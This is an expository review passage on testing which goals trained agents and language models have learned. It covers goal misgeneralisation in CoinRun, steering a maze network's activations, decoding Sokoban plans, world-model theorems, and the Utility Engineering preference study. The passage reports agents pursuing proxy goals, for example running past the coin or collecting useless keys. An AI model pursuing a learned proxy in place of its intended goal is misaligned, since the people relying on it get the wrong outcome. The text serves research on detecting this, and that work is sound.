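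A handwritten grammar avoids that problem. *Modeling Goal Selection with Program Synthesis* (Byers, Zhao and Niv, 2024) describes an agent that draws its goals from a small programming language. Its world contains three shapes, each with one of three outlines, one of three shades and one of two textures, which gives $18^3$, or 5,832, possible arrangements. The agent has to choose a goal before it knows where it will start, so it should choose one that is easy to reach from anywhere.

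A perfect planner would solve the task 5,832 times, once for each possible goal. The program-based agent instead samples a short program such as `three(circle)`, which means that all three shapes are circles. This program fits 216 arrangements, and the agent picks one at random. The grammar favours symmetrical arrangements, and some of these were the easiest to reach. Byers and colleagues call this overlap between symmetry and ease a coincidence, because it depends on how shapes change in this world.

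The last step also discards much of the structure. "Three circles" leaves the shades and textures open, but the agent commits to one exact arrangement and earns a reward only for matching it. Byers and colleagues made this choice for simplicity. They had no human data, so they leave open whether people choose goals this way.

### The experiment that nobody seems to have done

The most direct test would be to train an agent on goals that people invented and see whether it can achieve new ones. No published study appears to have done this with the bedroom games or the launching-game goals.

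The launching game would be the easier place to start. A policy could take a goal program as input and receive the program's score as reward. It could train on 300 of the 394 goals and be tested on the other 94 without further training. Because a computer can try all 36,000 shots, the researchers would know the best possible score for each goal. They could also edit a single clause, for example by making broken boxes worth more than the basket, and check whether the agent changed its shot to match the new goal. A single shot doesn't require a long plan, so the researchers would need the bedroom games to test goals that unfold over time.

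### What pretraining contributes

SIMA 2 and the coding agents learned from human text before reinforcement learning began. That text is full of goals with parts, so good performance doesn't show that maximising reward taught these agents to understand such goals. The agents that followed temporal logic formulas learned from scratch, so their results are easier to interpret, but they had help from automata and fixed vocabularies.

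The SIMA Team tested Gemini models on its training games without teaching them to play. The small model succeeded 3.2% of the time and a larger one 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts, so pretraining alone was not enough for these 2025 models to play well. But they may have failed because they had not learned to control the keyboard and mouse, since the same models can explain in words how to build a campfire.

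SIMA 2's knowledge of French and Mandarin is evidence for the opposite conclusion, because it must have come from pretraining. The agent's later training connected that knowledge to actions. The comparison with SIMA 1 is less informative because the two agents differ in their base model, data and training methods. The main results also don't separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of the imitation learning that preceded it.

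The ASKA experiment isolates learning from experience more cleanly, because SIMA 2 was already trained when it entered the game and improved using only its own attempts. It learned to find unfamiliar objects, such as a rain collector, and to use an unfamiliar crafting menu. These are new skills for carrying out instructions, but the experiment didn't test whether it also became better at combining the parts of a goal.

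Among studies of language models, *EvoIdeator* most clearly separates what reinforcement learning adds from what the model could already do, because it compares the same model before and after that training, with and without written criticism. Reinforcement learning improved the first drafts. Criticism then improved both versions' drafts by about the same amount, so the model could act on a list of separate faults before this training. But the original model had also been through earlier training beyond text prediction, so the comparison doesn't show that text prediction alone produced this ability.

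A stronger experiment would take two copies of a network, pretrain only one on text, give both the same reinforcement learning, and test them on new combinations of invented words. If "dax" means "put on top of" and "wug" means a particular block, the pretrained copy could not have learned what "don't dax the wug" requires from text alone. Pretraining might still help, because a model trained on millions of sentences containing "don't" has already learned how negation works. The copy without pretraining would show how much an agent can learn about negation from reward alone.

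## Tests of what goals a trained agent has learned

Suppose a robot is trained to fetch mugs in a kitchen where every mug is white and stands on the left-hand shelf, and it now brings the right object every time. It may have learned to fetch mugs, to fetch white things or to fetch whatever is on the left-hand shelf. All three goals lead to the same behaviour in that kitchen, so they earn the same reward, even though the reward function is defined only in terms of mugs. To find out which goal the robot learned, someone has to put a blue mug on the right-hand shelf or look inside the network.

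### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the best-known demonstration of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal. The researchers used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and generally ignored the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

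The goals "run to the right" and "run to the end wall" both fit this behaviour. To distinguish them, the researchers let the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept running right every time. But the *critic*, the part of the system that estimates values during training, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and a visible coin did not discernibly change those values. Two parts of the agent had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, so there may be no single goal that this agent learned.

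In another test, an agent that had practised walking to a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, though its training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered. A third agent was rewarded only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. Collecting keys became a goal in itself rather than a subgoal, so when the agent was tested in mazes with more keys than chests, it typically collected every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

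### Accidents, wrong goals and no goal

An agent can also reach the intended goal by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. It didn't seek out the coin and ran right past it.

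Langosco and colleagues also needed to distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one with no goal. They compared two explanations of a recorded path $\tau$: that the agent was pursuing some reward $R$, or that it was following some fixed rule $d$.

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is the plausibility of each reward or rule before anyone sees the path. In a small grid, the test gave a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed to a policy that walked to the goal's old location, and only about 7% to one that got stuck when it started from a new place. But every candidate goal was a single square, so the test couldn't have detected a goal with parts. The calculation also soon becomes infeasible in larger environments.

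Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use a looser definition in *Goal Misgeneralization*. An agent's behaviour is consistent with a goal if we can view the agent as performing the corresponding task well, whether or not it represents the goal internally. In one example, an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a guide that used the wrong order, the agent kept following and received repeated penalties, although it could observe its own rewards.

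Their definition also covers language models. The researchers gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked arithmetic problems with two unknown values each. In every example, the model's questions about both values came before the answer. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher still output "What's 6?" before the answer. The examples were consistent with both "ask for whatever is missing" and "always ask something first".

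### A newer model and a useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2025. The model received a maze as text, with instructions to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, and chose one move at a time. Rotating or reflecting the maze, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance. This is some evidence that the model was pursuing the goal itself, since an agent that had only learned to head for one corner would have failed when the goal moved.

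When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. In mazes with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key 67% of the time.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. Another possible explanation is their instructions, which describe at length how to use a key and stress that the agent needs one to open a door. Either way, a key that serves no purpose influences the model's behaviour, as it did with the chest-opening agent. The effect is mild, though, and GPT-OSS-20B is far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the result may not apply to them.

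### Reading and changing a network's activity

Behavioural tests can rule out a possible goal only if someone thinks of a situation where different goals would lead to different behaviour. Researchers therefore also examine the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes to turn an observation into an action.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some fact, such as the position of the goal, from a network's activations. A linear probe computes a score $w_k \cdot g$ for each possible answer $k$, where $g$ is the list of activations and $w_k$ is a list of learned weights. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. The kitchen robot's network might record the colour of the walls just because they appear in its camera images. A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself, so careful researchers compare it with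 a probe that receives only the raw observation.

An *intervention* tests whether the network uses the information. The researcher changes some activations while the network is running and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes as predicted.

### Moving the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that Langosco's group had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. Its choice could be partly predicted from three distances. A simple statistical model using them was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting "cheese".

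About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers laid out like the maze. In 11 of these channels, high values mark the position of the cheese. When the researchers set just one of the 32,768 activations to +5.5, at a spot without cheese, the agent often went there and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for spots far from the path to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels was slightly more effective, and moving the actual cheese was more effective still, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese's position.

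The researchers also replaced the activations of the 11 channels with those from a different maze. The network's preferred move at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly encode the cheese's location.

These interventions changed where the agent went, but not necessarily its goal. The 11 channels may simply represent where the cheese is, in which case changing them could send the agent to a different place while its goal was still to reach the cheese.

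A second kind of intervention is ambiguous in the same way. The researchers calculated the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted it while the network was running. The network became much less likely to head for the cheese. But by their own analysis, this was often equivalent to hiding the cheese from the network, and adding the difference had no effect.

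The researchers also found a set of changes that drew the agent towards the top-right corner. Applying both sets at once weakened the pull of the cheese and strengthened the pull of the corner. Alex Turner, who supervised the project, describes this as a limited but substantial way to mix and match the network's goals. The network seems to have two attractions that can be adjusted separately, but nobody has shown that it can combine them into a goal such as "the cheese, then the corner".

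A follow-up, *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, examined an agent with several things to collect. The network marks regions of interest with strongly negative activations, which move towards zero as the agent collects what is there. This resembles a list of remaining tasks, except that it lists places rather than tasks. Such a task list is one thing an agent needs to pursue a goal with several parts.

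An agent's objective has proved harder to identify than its belief about where the target is. *Trying to isolate objectives* trained a small agent on one reward and then on another, in the hope that the second round would mainly change the part of the network that stored the objective. Subtracting those changes from the original network should then have made the agent avoid the second reward. The agent did not tend to avoid it, even after some retraining to restore its skills. The second round had probably changed the agent's habits along with any objective, and the post acknowledges that a small network may have no separate objective to find.

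### A plan that researchers can read and redirect

In Sokoban, a puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game from reward, without a built-in model of what its moves do. Its network keeps a grid of activations that matches the board, and updates these activations three times before each move.

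The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, and their predictions, drawn as arrows, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, the predictions became more accurate, which suggests that the agent used the time to improve its plan. In some examples, the agent dropped a blocked route or assigned a box to a different target.

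To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, for each of the network's three layers they changed. For comparison, they added random weights of similar size.

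| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own route, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Route of a box, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random weights often worked too, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the network anywhere along the short route. The remaining difference is large, and is strong evidence that the agent acts on the plan decoded by the probes. The intervention changed the plan but not the goal, since an attempt counted only if the agent still got every box onto a target.

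Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further and partly worked out how a Sokoban network builds its plans. Some channels store future pushes, and the connections between them encode how each move changes a position. The network had therefore learned part of a model of its world from reward alone. Both studies examine routes, but neither looks for a representation of the goal those routes serve.

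### A language model's map of the maze

Arghal and colleagues combined their behavioural tests with probes of the same language model. A probe with one hidden layer, applied to the model's activations just before it started to reason about its next move, identified what was in each square of the maze with about 70% accuracy. A linear probe reached only 39% on 11-by-11 mazes. The hidden-layer probe often labelled several neighbouring squares as the goal and missed many walls, but its best estimate of the goal's position was less than two squares off on average, even in the largest mazes.

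About 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on this blurred map. The researchers conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than the lack of a goal. That is plausible, but with only four possible moves, some of these matches would occur by chance. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real maze better than they fitted the map, so the probe missed information that the model used.

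Reasoning lowered the accuracy of the map decoded by one kind of probe from 75% to 60%, but raised another kind's accuracy at predicting the next move from 41.5% to 66.5%. The probes did poorly on longer plans, getting at most 7.3% of five-move sequences entirely correct. Random guessing would get 0.1%, but that is easy to beat because paths often continue in a straight line.

The researchers then intervened on the model by copying activations from its run on one small maze into its run on another. The agent or the goal stood in a different place in each maze, so the right moves differed. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 runs. Copying every layer at once did change it, if the activations came from the text of the maze or from just before the answer. But replacing everything the network has computed about the text of the maze is close to showing it a different maze.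 These experiments are therefore little evidence of where the model stores its goal, or in what form.

### What an agent must know about its world

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any sufficiently capable agent must have learned a world model, whatever its design or training. The agent in their theorem is a goal-conditioned policy whose goals come from a small part of linear temporal logic. A basic goal requires something to be true now, at the next step or eventually. More complex goals can be sequences of basic goals or choices between such sequences.

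The *depth* $n$ is the number of basic goals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. By the theorem, an observer can then work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone.

To find out how reliable the kitchen robot's gripper is, we can give the robot a goal with two options. In ten attempts with the same movement, it must grasp the mug either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. Each option starts with a different action, so the robot's first action reveals its choice. If the gripper works 80% of the time, an ideal robot prefers "more than 7", which has a 68% chance, to "at most 7". But it prefers "at most 8", which has a 62% chance, to "more than 8". We can therefore estimate the gripper's reliability by finding where the robot's preference switches,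 which here is at about eight successes in ten.

If $P$ is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and $\hat P$ is the estimate, the error satisfies

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $P = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.19 at depth 11 and 0.06 at depth 101. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model of its world. But for a rare event, such as an accident with a probability of one in a thousand, the bound at depth 101 is 0.0047, almost five times the probability, so the agent's model may assign the accident a probability of zero.

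The requirement also doesn't apply to an agent that is good only at achieving goals for the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's choices need not contain any information about the transition probabilities.

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state, makes no random choices, and can get from any state to any other, so the environment can't contain, for example, a door that locks permanently behind the agent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the first two assumptions. In practice, the agent may not need to be competent at every goal either. Richens and colleagues tested agents in a random environment with 20 states. These agents failed some goals completely, but their choices still yielded an accurate model on average.

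This is the strongest general result about what flexible agents learn, but it concerns their knowledge of the world. The observer supplies the goals, so the theorem doesn't show which goals an agent would pursue if left alone, or whether it represents "the mug, then the plate" as two parts. As Richens and colleagues point out, it also doesn't show that the agent uses its world model to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem, and it would have no internal parts to reuse.

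### One score for every outcome

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for values in language models by asking them to choose. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. They asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, so that the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

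$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$, the standard normal distribution function, converts the difference into a probability. If $x$ averages 1 and $y$ averages 0, and each has a spread of 1, the model should choose $x$ about 76% of the time.

The fit was better for larger models. They were also less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring a parrot to a book, a book to a bicycle and a bicycle to a parrot. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models develop value systems of their own as they get larger.

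Fitting a utility function to an agent may prove little, because Richens and colleagues note that it may be possible to assign a utility function and a set of beliefs even to an agent that acts at random. But a model that chose by tossing a coin would fail Mazeika and colleagues' test, since a quarter of its triples would be circular. A rate below 1% is therefore good evidence of consistency. Richens and colleagues also cite Raman and colleagues (2024) to argue that most current systems don't satisfy the strong assumptions in classical theories of rational choice. This is compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' result, because avoiding circular preferences is only one of those assumptions.

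The way the researchers ask about preferences is a more serious concern. Their method records some inconsistency as indifference. A model that always chooses the first option scores 50–50 once they combine the answers from both orders, just as an indifferent model would. This matters less for the larger models, which answered more consistently when the researchers varied the question. But even perfectly consistent answers are still only stated preferences. A model may rank the parrot above the book because people generally would, and still do nothing to obtain a parrot when it acts as an agent.

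Even if the utilities do describe real values, they don't show whether those values are built from simpler ones, because the method scores each outcome as a separate item. For example, it can't show whether a model values "a parrot and a cage" by combining the values it gives to each.

### Whether anyone has found a goal with reusable parts

The maze network has movable locations, the Sokoban agent has editable routes, and the language models have preference scores, but none of these studies shows an internal goal with reusable parts. A reusable part would be a piece of a network's activity that controls one aspect of a goal, such as a prohibition, and controls the same aspect when the network pursues a different goal.

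The experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues comes closest to showing that a network represents a whole goal made from reusable subgoals. Their internal adjustment for "go to blue" also worked in new sequences of subgoals, but a separate controller put the sequences together, so the experiment shows only that the subgoals are reusable. StructLTL, the agent that follows temporal logic formulas, has reusable codes for facts such as "crate", but its designers built in the rule for combining them.

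A direct test seems feasible with existing agents. Researchers could train a robot on instructions such as "visit green, then red, and avoid blue", and look for the activations that represent "avoid blue". They could then copy those activations into a run with only the instruction "visit yellow". If the robot still went to yellow but walked around the blue zones, and if the same worked for "then red", the network would have learned a goal with reusable parts. If the robot went somewhere else or got stuck, it may have learned each instruction as a whole.
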